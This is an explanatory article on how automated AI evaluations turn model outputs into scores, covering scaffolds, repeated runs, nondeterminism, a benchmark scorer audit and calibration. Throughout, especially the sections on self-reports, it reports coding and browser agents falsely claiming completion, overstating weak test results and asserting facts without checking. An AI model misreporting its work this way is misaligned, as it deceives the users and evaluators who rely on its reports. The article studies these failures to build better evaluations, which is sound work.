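# Reproducible scoring in automated AI evaluation: what a score should be computed from, and how to version the scoring rules

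## What happens between a model's output and its published score?

An automated evaluation of an AI system is a test that software administers and marks. A program gives the system a set of questions or tasks, stores the responses, and summarizes the results as a figure such as "62% accuracy". Developers quote these figures when they release a model, and companies and governments use them to judge what a model is fit for or how much harm it could do. The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. It counts an evaluation as automated when no human directly judges the individual answers.

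A model's output goes through about half a dozen steps before it becomes a published score, and at most of them someone had to choose between reasonable rules. So two evaluators can start from identical output and publish different scores without either making a mistake.

### From test item to run record

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the test item, such as one multiple-choice question, one photographed prescription to transcribe, or one bug to fix. An item usually comes with a ground truth, the reference answer or state that the evaluator checks the work against. For a bug fix, the ground truth might be a set of tests that a correct repair should pass.

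The system under test, meaning the model or agent being evaluated, then receives the item and generates output. A plain question needs one reply, but an agent works in a loop run by the scaffold, a layer of code around the model. The scaffold assembles each prompt from the task description, the list of tools and the history so far. It interprets the model's text as a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string, runs any tool called, returns the result to the model, and stops after some number of steps. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that all of these choices affect the score, yet published scores are usually reported under the model's name alone. It gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, where the model scored 45.9%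 under a standardized scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% under Anthropic's Claude Code.

The run record is everything the evaluator stores about one attempt: the prompts, outputs, tool calls, settings, and final state of the environment. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log file for every evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log holds each item's input, output, target and score, along with the model, its generation settings and any errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators to keep the model version, the provider that served it, and the identifier of the exact code they ran, because without these the logs may be impossible to interpret later. Evaluators can't recover what the record leaves out. For example, they can't run a new test next year on the files an agent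 edited if nobody saved those files.

### From run record to metric

*Custom Scorers*, a documentation page for the widely used evaluation toolkit lm-evaluation-harness, divides scoring into four steps that begin once the record exists: filtering the raw response, scoring it, reducing repeated attempts to one value, and aggregating over items.

Filtering is mostly answer extraction, or finding the answer inside the text. Suppose the target is 42 and a model replies, "42 is tempting, but the answer is 17." UK AISI's *Scorers* describes two of Inspect's built-in rules that give different results here. `includes()` marks the reply correct because the target appears somewhere in the output, while `match()`, in its default setting, marks it wrong because the target isn't at the end. `match()` is plainly the better choice for this reply, but many cases are less clear. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*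 (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, lists answer extraction, the handling of invalid responses and partial credit among the settings that have several defensible values.

Code called the scorer then turns each run record into a result, which is a verdict on that attempt. The scorer may compare strings, run tests, or send the output to a judge, a second language model that grades it.

Evaluators often give the same item to a system several times, since its output varies, and then need a rule for combining the verdicts. Inspect takes the mean unless told otherwise, as UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* documents. The default in lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring and Metrics* is `take_first`, which keeps the first attempt and ignores the rest. Two other rules are common for agents. Suppose an agent attempts one item $m$ times and succeeds $c$ times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in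 *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard estimators:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

The fraction in pass@k is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $m$ all fail, so pass@k estimates the chance that at least one succeeds. pass^k estimates the chance that all $k$ succeed. Averaging either estimate over all items gives the metric reported in the table.

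The complete set of these rules, from run record to metric, is the scoring policy. A little notation helps from here on. Call the run records $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and the policy $p$. The policy supplies one function that produces a verdict from each record,

$$v_i = f_p(r_i),$$

and another that produces the metric from all the verdicts,

$$\text{metric} = g_p(v_1, \dots, v_n).$$

Answer extraction and grading are part of $f_p$, and combining repeated attempts and averaging over items are part of $g_p$. The ground truth must either be in the record, as it is in Inspect's logs, or be supplied with the policy.

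### One patch, several scores

A coding agent receives a bug report, submits a patch and ends with the message "all tests pass". The evaluator then runs ten tests of its own on the patched program, and seven pass and three fail.

The run record now contains a self-report, which is the agent's statement about its own work, and an observed result, which the evaluator's code measured. The verdict depends on which of them $f_p$ reads, and by what rule:

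| What $f_p$ reads | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's closing message | 1 if the message claims success | 1 |
| The evaluator's test results | Share of tests that pass | 0.7 |
| The evaluator's test results | 1 only if every test passes | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct in each row. The top row measures what the agent claims, though, and a reader who sees "100%" in a results table will assume that it measures working patches. (Which inputs deserve to count is the subject of the next section.)

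The agent may not be lying, since it may have run the tests it had, seen them pass, and reported that. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a preprint on agents that extend a program stage by stage, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the evaluator's hidden tests. The pass rate over all stages was 50.4%, so stages that passed the agent's own tests were only slightly more likely than average to pass the hidden ones. Another preprint, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), found that of the requests that ten models failed on their first attempts, 59% had followed a clean local test run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes how agents overstate genuine test results. One agent rebuilt a plugin, passed a 19-millisecond test against a mock client, and reported that the plugin should start normally,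 although the test had never touched the real services.

Repeated attempts can be scored in several ways. Say the agent tries the same bug twice more and both new patches pass all ten tests. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the three verdicts are 0, 1 and 1. Keeping only the first attempt gives 0. The mean is 0.67, pass@2 is 1 (any two of the three attempts include a success), and pass^2 is 0.33 (only one of the three possible pairs consists of two successes). The mean measures how often the agent succeeds, pass@2 whether it can succeed given a second try, and pass^2 whether it can be depended on. These scores can differ widely in practice. Bjarnason and colleagues computed a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% from the same ten runs of a coding model called DeepSWE-preview.

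### Rescoring, rerunning and reimplementing

An evaluator who calls a score reproducible may be making any of three claims.

- Rescoring: anyone who applies policy $p$ to the stored records $r_1, \dots, r_n$ gets the same number.
- Rerunning: the same system attempts the items afresh, which yields new records, and the number computed from those comes out close to the old one.
- Reimplementing: somebody else writes their own code for $p$, and it agrees with the original code on the same records.

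People slide between these claims easily, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

Rescoring can be exact. By the time it starts, generation is over, and whatever chance went into the agent's work has settled into a file. If $f_p$ and $g_p$ are ordinary deterministic code that reads only that file and the ground truth, they have no route to a different answer. Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, built their scorer this way. Four models transcribed 200 handwritten Indian prescriptions three times each, and a function with no network call and no model in it compared each of the 2,400 stored transcriptions with a human-made reference. The team rescored one batch in full and reproduced every per-record value exactly. That is a single preprint and a check by its own authors, but the result is what one would expect from the design. (The paper also prints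 a "run-to-run spread" with a standard deviation of about 15 points. That figure pools runs over all 200 prescriptions, easy and hard, so it can't tell anyone how far a rerun would move the score.)

Scores are no longer exactly reproducible when $f_p$ calls a live model. *GREP* (2026), a preprint on scoring generated room scenes, evaluated 12 scenes repeatedly and used hashes (short digital fingerprints of a file) to confirm that the inputs were identical each time. The scores still varied enough that a gap of less than about 4 points between two models' ten-scene averages could come from the evaluation alone. Storing the judge's answers as well makes the scores reproducible. *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026) caches every judgment, so later scoring passes read the cache and give the same result. Tools do not always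 make clear whether rescoring can call a live model. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* presents the command `inspect score` as a way to score a stored log without generating the outputs again, but the command can still contact the model endpoint named in the log, as UK AISI's *inspect score* warns.

### Why a fresh run gives a different number

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so identical prompts should give identical replies, but on hosted services they don't always.

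Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the customer can't see the other users or the batch size. The batch size affects how the hardware splits up its sums, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that token.

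The lab also showed how to fix the problem. As *GYROval* (2026) recounts, 1,000 temperature-zero runs of one open-weight model produced 80 different completions. With software that keeps the order of operations fixed at every batch size, all 1,000 agreed, but throughput fell by roughly a third. An evaluator who hosts the model can accept that slowdown, but the customer of a hosted service doesn't have that choice, and hosted services currently don't guarantee identical outputs. Different hardware can also change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports results for the same benchmarks under 12 runtime configurations, and its conference version lists GPU count, GPU version and batch size as changes that can alter responses significantly.

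Bjarnason and colleagues have the largest measurement of how much agents' scores vary between identical runs. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One model's scores at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Temperature zero did not narrow the spread, whereas *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, attributes a large reduction in variance to it. Both findings can probably be right, because a grammar item ends after a short answer, while an agent's runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and can drift further apart over the rest.

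Results on single items vary more between runs than total scores do. In *WatchPoint* (2026), the same coding model attempted 980 tasks twice at temperature zero, and 113 of them flipped between pass and fail. Rankings can be more stable than scores. Across three rounds of *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents finished first, second and last each time. Some systems are also more consistent than others. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks; 42 tasks succeeded every time and six never did, so pass@1 (87.2%) and pass@5 (88.0%) were nearly equal. Consistency seems to depend largely on how many items are at the edge of what a system can do. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model, and half of the 32 test points passed in some of five runs and failed in others.

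Similar scores across runs also don't show that a coding agent is deterministic. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail test gives the same verdict to very different patches, so close agreement between runs shows only that the scorer is stable.

Detecting small gains therefore requires repeated runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarizes a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. Papers routinely report gains of 2 or 3 points from one run each.

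### When two programs implement one policy

Reimplementing a scoring policy fails because written descriptions of the policy leave things out. If an evaluator reports "accuracy over five attempts", readers can't tell whether to average the five or keep the first. Someone who relies on Inspect's defaults will get a different number from someone who relies on lm-evaluation-harness's defaults, even if they score the same records.

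Feeding identical outputs to several scorers isolates the effect of the scoring code. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) does this with two toolkits for image and audio models, lmms-eval and VLMEvalKit. More often, researchers also regenerate the outputs, so a mismatch could come from the code or from the new run. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compared scores from its own harness with published scores in 18 cases and found a median gap of about two points, which reruns alone might produce. Two coding benchmarks differed by roughly 13 points, which the preprint attributes to different generation or post-processing choices in the original scripts.

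The set of test items can change even if nobody changes the policy. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran parts of HELM, a public benchmark suite that releases its records, and compared results item by item. On one benchmark, no items could be compared because a data-processing library had changed the order of the dataset's rows, so the same recipe selected different test items.

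## Which inputs should a score be computed from?

Exact rescoring guarantees only that a policy gives the same number again. Whether that number is meaningful depends on the inputs to $f_p$. A run record usually holds several kinds of data relevant to the same question, and they may conflict.

A reasonable test of an input is whether it would have come out differently if the work had been bad. An agent can write "all tests pass" about a broken patch as easily as about a working one, whereas the evaluator's own tests usually fail on a broken patch. By this standard, the common score inputs rank roughly as follows, strongest first:

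| Score input | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Executed outcome, or a comparison with ground truth | Whether the work is right on the cases checked | Cases nobody checked, and how the system got there |
| Recorded actions | What the system did, and in what order | Whether the actions achieved anything |
| Extracted answer | What the system answered | Whether the answer is right, until someone compares it with ground truth |
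| A judge's reading | Whether the work looks right to another model | Whatever the judge couldn't see |
| Self-report | What the system claims | Whether the claim is true |

Extracted answers and self-reports are easy to confuse because the model writes both. An extracted answer such as "The answer is 17" is the work itself, so the scorer can compare it with ground truth. No answer key can confirm a statement about the work, such as "I checked this twice."

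Executed outcomes vary a lot in strength as evidence. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, tested an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. Checking whether PostgreSQL accepts the translated code is a weak test, because PostgreSQL accepts a function without looking up the names inside it. For that reason, about 78% of the acceptances proved nothing. The team also ran 216 pieces of code on a real Oracle database and compared the original code's behaviour with that of the translations. Only 108 translations were demonstrably correct, and only on the inputs that the team tried. Of the 114 translations that the agent's own checks had accepted, 25 were wrong or unverifiable.

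Recorded actions rank lower because an action can appear to succeed without achieving anything. In a run from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a success response that the experimenters had forged, and declared the task finished without checking the order. A scorer that relied on the recorded response would also have counted the return as successful.

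Some requirements can be checked only from an agent's actions, not from the outcome. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, gives separate verdicts on outcome and process. An agent can file the correct banking dispute without first giving the customer the required disclosures. The bank's records show whether the agent filed the dispute, but only the transcript shows whether it gave the disclosures first. The ranking of inputs therefore applies to each question separately.

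Who made the record also matters. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades evidence about agents by where it comes from. Test runs that a developer submits get a credit of 0.85, provided they match the assessed version of the code, and the assessor repeats a random sample where possible. Evidence that anyone can rerun ranks higher, and tests by an independent third party rank higher still. The preprint describes these credits as uncalibrated conventions, so 0.85 is a policy choice, not an estimate of how often developers' runs are accurate.

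### When two inputs disagree

Grynets and colleagues work at EPAM Systems, a software company, and their preprint of October 2026 sets out a rule for conflicts between inputs. It sorts the sources of a score into four levels:

1. Verifiable outcomes decide. These include running the work, comparing it with a reference system, and checking it against labelled ground truth.
2. Human annotation comes next. It is practical only for small samples, but it is the only source for what somebody intended.
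3. Static checks by a program, such as whether the output has the right structure, are objective about the text of the work but don't show how it behaves.
4. A language-model judge is advisory. It may sort, prioritize and explain, but it never decides whether to accept the work.

When two levels disagree on the same question, the evaluator always uses the verdict from the higher one and records the disagreement, which is often the most informative result of the run. The list omits the system's self-report, which a companion scale in the same preprint ranks lowest, as evidence that detects nothing independently.

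This is a design rule, and the numbers offered for it are suggestive at best. In earlier work by Grynets and colleagues, 72.0% of the generated code ran when the model had no specification, and 97.3% ran when it had one. But on 42 probes against a live Oracle database, the number of correct results was 19 with or without the specification, so code can run far more often without behaving any better. They argue that a judge reading the code would have scored both versions about equally and missed the jump in how much of it ran. That's plausible but untested, because the experiment excluded judges.

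Other teams have arrived at similar rules. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge's approval never overrides a rejection by a mechanical check. The judge is still used because it can catch errors of meaning that mechanical checks can't. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, grades every objective quantity with deterministic code and then has a model audit the grades. Adjudicators check the auditing model's stated reasons against the rubric instead of simply accepting its score, because its reasons can include requirements that aren't in the rubric.

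All of these rules assume that somebody knows which questions code can settle and which need a judge. Language models seem to be bad at telling them apart. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models agreed with one another on the obvious cases but also made the same errors on the cases that mattered. The agent data behind this finding cover only 73 criteria from a single credit agent, with confidence intervals about 35 points wide, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

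The hierarchy also can't help where no higher source exists, as EPAM's own comparison of chatbots illustrates. All three finalists passed every run, and the team selected GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the highest and steadiest correctness scores (a mean of 0.995, against 0.989 and 0.977 for the others). But a judge had produced those correctness scores, and the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same model family as the winner. Grynets and colleagues call the selection provisional and list the shared family as a limitation. (How far evaluators can trust a judge is the subject of a later section.)

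### The ComtradeBench audit

ComtradeBench provides the most thorough account of a scorer that used the wrong input, written by the benchmark's own developers. The benchmark gives an agent a data-extraction task modelled on public trade statistics. The agent has to fetch every page of a simulated data service, retry when it fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records with metadata and a log of its run. A random seed determines all the data, so the evaluator always has the exact set of correct records.

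*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) traced an odd pattern in a published leaderboard to two faults, one in the scorer and one in the scaffold. Kimi and Claude, models from two unrelated companies, had identical mean scores of 97.5 out of 100, and a fixed script that used no language model scored 96.8.

The scorer was deterministic code that awarded points on six dimensions. Thirty of its 100 points were for correctness, but the code computed them by comparing the number of submitted rows with the row count in the agent's own metadata. Another 15 points, for robustness, depended on whether the agent's log mentioned retries. No dimension compared the submitted records with the true ones.

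The team tested the scorer by feeding it prepared submissions, a method that works on most scorers. With a well-formed report, correct and fabricated records both scored 0.987 on a scale from 0 to 1. A submission with no records still scored 0.648. Correct records lost 0.398 if the accompanying report contradicted them. The score therefore tracked the self-report rather than the data.

The repair was to compare the submitted records with the ones that the seed had generated. If an agent submits $s$ rows, $d$ of which are distinct true records, and there are $g$ true records in total, then its precision is $d/s$, its recall is $d/g$, and the new score is their harmonic mean:

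$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{s+g}$$

Suppose there are 100 true records and the agent submits 110 rows, made up of 95 distinct true records and 15 duplicates or summary rows. Its score is 190/210, or about 0.90. A fabricated set has $d = 0$ and scores 0. This scorer is as deterministic as the old one.

The other fault was that the scaffold did the work. It retried failed requests, removed duplicates and summary rows, fetched all the pages and submitted the result, so the model only filled slots in a template. Zhang and colleagues write a score as

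$$S(m, c, j),$$

where $m$ is the model, $c$ the scaffold and $j$ the scorer. In the earlier notation, $m$ and $c$ together produce the run record $r$, and $j$ is the function $f_p$ that grades it. A leaderboard holds $c$ and $j$ fixed at some $c_0$ and $j_0$, and readers then treat the differences that remain as differences between models. That reading fails if $c_0$ makes all the decisions that matter, because every competent model then produces the same record. It also fails if $j_0$ isn't criterion-valid, which here means that better work always gets a higher score.

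The team tested both faults together by running seven models on one of the benchmark's tasks, removing duplicates, with five seeds each. They used the production scaffold and then a slim one that left every decision to the model, and they graded each attempt with both scorers:

| Scaffold | Model | $F_1$ | Old scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Each of the seven | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Slim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
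| Slim | Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Slim | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| Slim | GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Slim | GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| Slim | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |
| Slim | GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Under the production scaffold, all seven models submitted byte-identical data, so no scorer could have distinguished between them. Replacing only the scorer raises all seven scores from 0.987 to 1.000. The perfect scores are accurate, but they are due to the scaffold rather than the models.

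Replacing the scaffold alone gives misleading scores. The old scorer separated four models by up to 0.18 although all four had perfect data, and it gave Llama more than half marks for records that were all wrong. With both the scaffold and the scorer repaired, four models still tie at 1.000. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that the models now separate fully, though the tie now reflects equally good work.

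A larger run, with eight models, five tasks and ten seeds per task, produced a wider spread. Claude Fable 5 came first with a mean $F_1$ of 0.974 and never scored below 0.824. GPT-5 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly equal means (0.930 and 0.924), but GPT-5's worst run scored 0, while Haiku's scored 0.787. GPT-4o averaged 0.805 and also had runs that scored 0. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.000 on every run.

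Those last zeros are hard to interpret because the slim scaffold also required each model to write out the whole cleaned record set. Llama could fetch about 83% of the rows when the scaffold handled the submission, but it failed to submit them when it had to do everything itself. Its zero therefore reflects both bad decisions and trouble producing a long output. The team dropped a sixth task for a related reason. It required 750 rows, more than a single submission could hold, so every model failed it.

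The old scorer also misled its developers. Before the audit, they had registered the hypothesis that steadily increasing stress hurts agents more than constant stress of the same average intensity. Under the scorer they had named in advance, GPT-5's results supported the hypothesis, with a difference of 0.011 and a p-value of 0.034. When they graded the same attempts against ground truth, the difference was about zero, because the original difference came entirely from scoring dimensions unrelated to whether the data were correct.

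All of this evidence comes from one preprint about one small benchmark, ComtradeBench. The released version still uses the old scorer by default, which the team kept as an object of study. Anyone who runs the benchmark without changing the scorer will reproducibly get the invalid scores.

### Do the same faults occur elsewhere?

The audit suggests that a deterministic scorer can still be invalid. This is also true as a matter of logic, since a scorer can give the same record the same wrong verdict every time. The PostgreSQL acceptance check is another example, because its results are perfectly repeatable but show only whether the translation loads, not whether it works.

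Zhang and colleagues probed the deterministic scorers of two other benchmarks and found no such fault, so the problem does not apply to deterministic scorers in general. τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, compares the final state of a database with the expected one. A replayed successful attempt scored 1.0, but the score fell to 0.0 when the team corrupted a database entry or the answer and kept the format intact. They also tried five prepared submissions on each of 400 items from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, and its scorer marked all 2,000 correctly. However, this scorer checks a function call against a specification, so a pass shows that the call is valid but not that running it would succeed.

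The lesson about scaffolds has broader but weaker support. τ-bench ships with four scaffolds, and switching between them changed the same model's score by up to 0.267 and reordered the ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another. Each combination of model and scaffold was tested on only 15 tasks, with one attempt per task, so chance variation is about as large as the differences. Zhang and colleagues present these figures as estimates and don't claim statistical significance.

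The model sometimes matters more than the scaffold. In EPAM's tests of an office-automation agent, the average number of changes the agent made per run, such as creating a ticket or sending an email, ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across four scaffolds with the same model, and from 0.5 to 1.8 across six models with the same scaffold. These were single runs, and more changes aren't necessarily better. Still, the results suggest that the scaffold's effect on scores varies by benchmark, and that evaluators have to measure it.

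An evaluator who finds that the scaffold made the decisions has two honest options, to give them back to the model or to relabel the score as the performance of the whole system. A customer buying a finished product may want to know the whole system's performance. Zhang and colleagues sort benchmarks by the claims they support. A claim about the model's capability requires a valid scorer, a scaffold that leaves the relevant decisions to the model, and a replayable run. τ-bench supports a claim about a model and scaffold together, and ComtradeBench as shipped supports only a claim about how well an agent's report complies with the format.

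### Scoring the evidence behind an answer

An agent can also reach a right answer in a way the task forbids. For example, a task might ask whether a salesperson could have known by 5 March that a customer was about to leave. The agent finds a report dated 12 March and says yes. The customer was about to leave, but the report didn't exist on 5 March, so the answer rests on evidence the salesperson couldn't have had.

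Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, proposes to catch such cases by treating recorded actions as a score input in their own right. For each task, a machine-readable contract lists what the agent has to check, which documents count as evidence, and who could see them at what time. Software drafts the contract from an observed run and a person corrects it. The scorer then gives one score for the answer, $S_\text{ans}$, and another for the path, $S_\text{traj}$, and combines them:

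$$S_\text{adj} = (w_a S_\text{ans} + w_t S_\text{traj})(1-v)^2$$

Here $w_a$ and $w_t$ are weights that add up to 1, and $v$ is the rate at which the agent broke access or time limits. At $v = 0.5$ the score falls to a quarter, so an agent can't make up for frequent violations with correct answers.

Flynt claims three formal properties for the framework:

- Answer scores depend on ground truth taken from the event log, the documents and the access rules, and never on another model's opinion.
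- The same event log, recorded actions and configuration always give the same path score.
- The framework covers only failures that leave a trace in the evidence path, such as using a forbidden document or claiming that something doesn't exist without looking for it. Style and persuasiveness are out of scope.

In the preprint's main example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether a certain page existed in a company's files. The page existed, but the model said it didn't and gave a fluent explanation without ever having opened the page. GroundEval scored the answer 0.000 and the path 0.273, which gives 0.191 overall with weights of 0.30 and 0.70 respectively. Two judges that saw only the question and the response scored the response 0.90 (Kimi-K2.6) and 0.85 (ChatGPT-5.5).

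This shows how much a judge can miss when it reads only prose. It doesn't show that the judges reason badly, because Flynt gave them neither the answer key nor the record of the agent's searches. It's also weak evidence for scoring the path, since the agent's answer was wrong and checking it against an answer key would have caught the error. The other two worked examples, with answer scores of 0.000 and 0.062, are weak evidence for the same reason. The more interesting case, a right answer reached by an invalid route, appears in the argument but not in the examples.

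There is also reason for some caution about the numbers. One example reports seven access violations and an adjusted score of 0.230, but the weighted sum is already 0.230 before any penalty (0.60 × 0.384), so the penalty apparently wasn't applied. Only one model was tested, on 96 questions about a simulated company. On two of the three question types, it gave worse answers with access to the files than without, which raises doubts about the questions or the setup.

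Flynt acknowledges three limits of its method. It works only on agents whose tool calls an adapter can capture. Evidence that someone pasted into the prompt beforehand leaves no record, so the scorer can't check it. And a contract drafted from one run covers only what that run touched, so a human reviewer has to notice what's missing. The ComtradeBench lesson applies here too, because a contract with a gap gives the same wrong score every time.

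### How often are agents' claims about their own work true?

Published error rates for agents' reports range from a few percent to nearly 90%, largely because they are percentages of different things. Ranking the reports last would be overly cautious if they were nearly always accurate.

The least worrying figures cover everything an agent says while it works. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) checked the statements Claude made while writing a 21,000-line program. They were accurate 94.3% of the time when Claude reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. About one response in four or five contained at least one error. The study covered one project and one family of models.

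An agent's claim that it completed a task is a much worse input. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, four of six text-based agents declared completion in 99–100% of the runs in which the experimenters interfered with the website, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but their claims were no more accurate. The experimenters designed these tasks to be hard, so error rates on ordinary tasks are probably lower.

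Other studies measure the share of failures in which the agent claimed success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a share of 75.8% on AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, among agent designs that signal completion explicitly. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. In *RUIBench* (2026), where agents operate robots, the share was 87.5%. EPAM also found large differences between models. GPT-4o changed nothing in 27 of 49 office tasks and claimed success in 14 of those 27, while GPT-5.5 changed nothing in 28 and claimed success in only 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never claimed success without changing something, though the team hadn't yet checked whether their changes were right.

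Some easily quoted percentages are shares of failures, not error rates. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. This doesn't mean that 22.58% of reports were false. Likewise, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found that 69.3% of unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved, but that figure doesn't measure how common unfaithful claims are.

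For scoring, accuracy isn't even the right quantity. What matters is how much a claim changes the odds that the work succeeded. *CURA* (2026) gives enough counts to work this out for two agents on the same 361 computer-use tasks:

| Agent | Success rate when it claimed completion | Success rate when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3.7-plus | 267 of 331 (80.7%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 96 of 214 (44.9%) | 17 of 147 (11.6%) |

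The stronger agent's claims of completion were right far more often, but only because it succeeded at most tasks anyway, so they gave an evaluator almost no new information. The weaker agent's claims of completion were wrong more often than right, yet its self-reports were informative, partly because it admitted failure 142 times, which the stronger agent never did. *CURA* suggests that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but a comparison of two agents that differ in many ways is weak evidence for that. Still, *CURA* is right that an evaluator can't apply the same discount to every system's self-reports.

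Agents seem to make many false claims because they don't look at the scene again. In *RUIBench*, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without another look, and Codex made 92.1%. The agents often already had the evidence, since a fresh judge given only the last images the agent had received recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Telling agents which of their actions had failed lowered the share of failures that ended in a completion claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

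Other false claims overstate what a real check showed, like the plugin report described earlier. Another coding agent in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had created a new branch in the main repository, while the requested change belonged on a branch in a contributor's own copy. A scorer that checked the contributor's branch would have found the change missing.

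### When the self-report is what the test measures

A policy that excluded self-reports altogether would rule out evaluations that test the self-reports themselves. Evaluators may want to know whether a system admits failure, or whether it is right about 90% of the time when it says it's 90% sure. Developers already run tests of this kind. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims.

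The objection is right, so the rule should be narrower. A self-report can be an input when the test is about the report itself, but the scorer has to check it against evidence from another source. EPAM's count of unbacked claims follows this rule by comparing the claims in the agent's final message with the recorded changes.

Calibration tests are the cleanest example. A system is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often it turns out to be right. A common measure is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. If the system states a probability $p$ that its work is correct, and $y$ is 1 if the work is correct and 0 if it isn't, the score for that item is

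$$(p - y)^2,$$

and lower is better. A system that says it's 90% sure and turns out to be wrong gets $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$. If it turns out to be right, it gets $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$.

The evaluator can safely take $p$ from the system because lying about it doesn't pay. Suppose that the work is correct with probability $q$. The expected score is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. If $q$ is 0.5, stating 0.9 gives an expected score of 0.41, while stating 0.5 gives 0.25.

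An agent that announces completion without expressing doubt is in effect stating $p = 1$. Each false announcement then scores 1 and each true one scores 0, so the average score is the share of announcements that are false. For the four browser agents that almost always declared completion, the average would be 0.54 to 0.85. They would have got a better, lower score by stating 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

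All of this depends on the evaluator observing the outcome $y$. If UI-TARS-1.5-7B had attached a probability of 0.9 to each of its 214 completion claims, 44.9% of which were true, its average Brier score would be 0.449 × 0.01 + 0.551 × 0.81, or about 0.45, which is very poor. If the evaluator had instead used the agent's claims as the outcomes, $y$ would be 1 every time and the average would be 0.01.

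## How can what the model writes be kept apart from what the evaluator computes?

A 1 that came from a test run looks the same as a 1 that came from the agent's closing message, so the score alone doesn't show whether it rests on an observed outcome or on the agent's claim. Preventing this mix-up requires a rule that the scorer treats any text written by the system under test as material to grade and never accepts claims in it about the result as fact.

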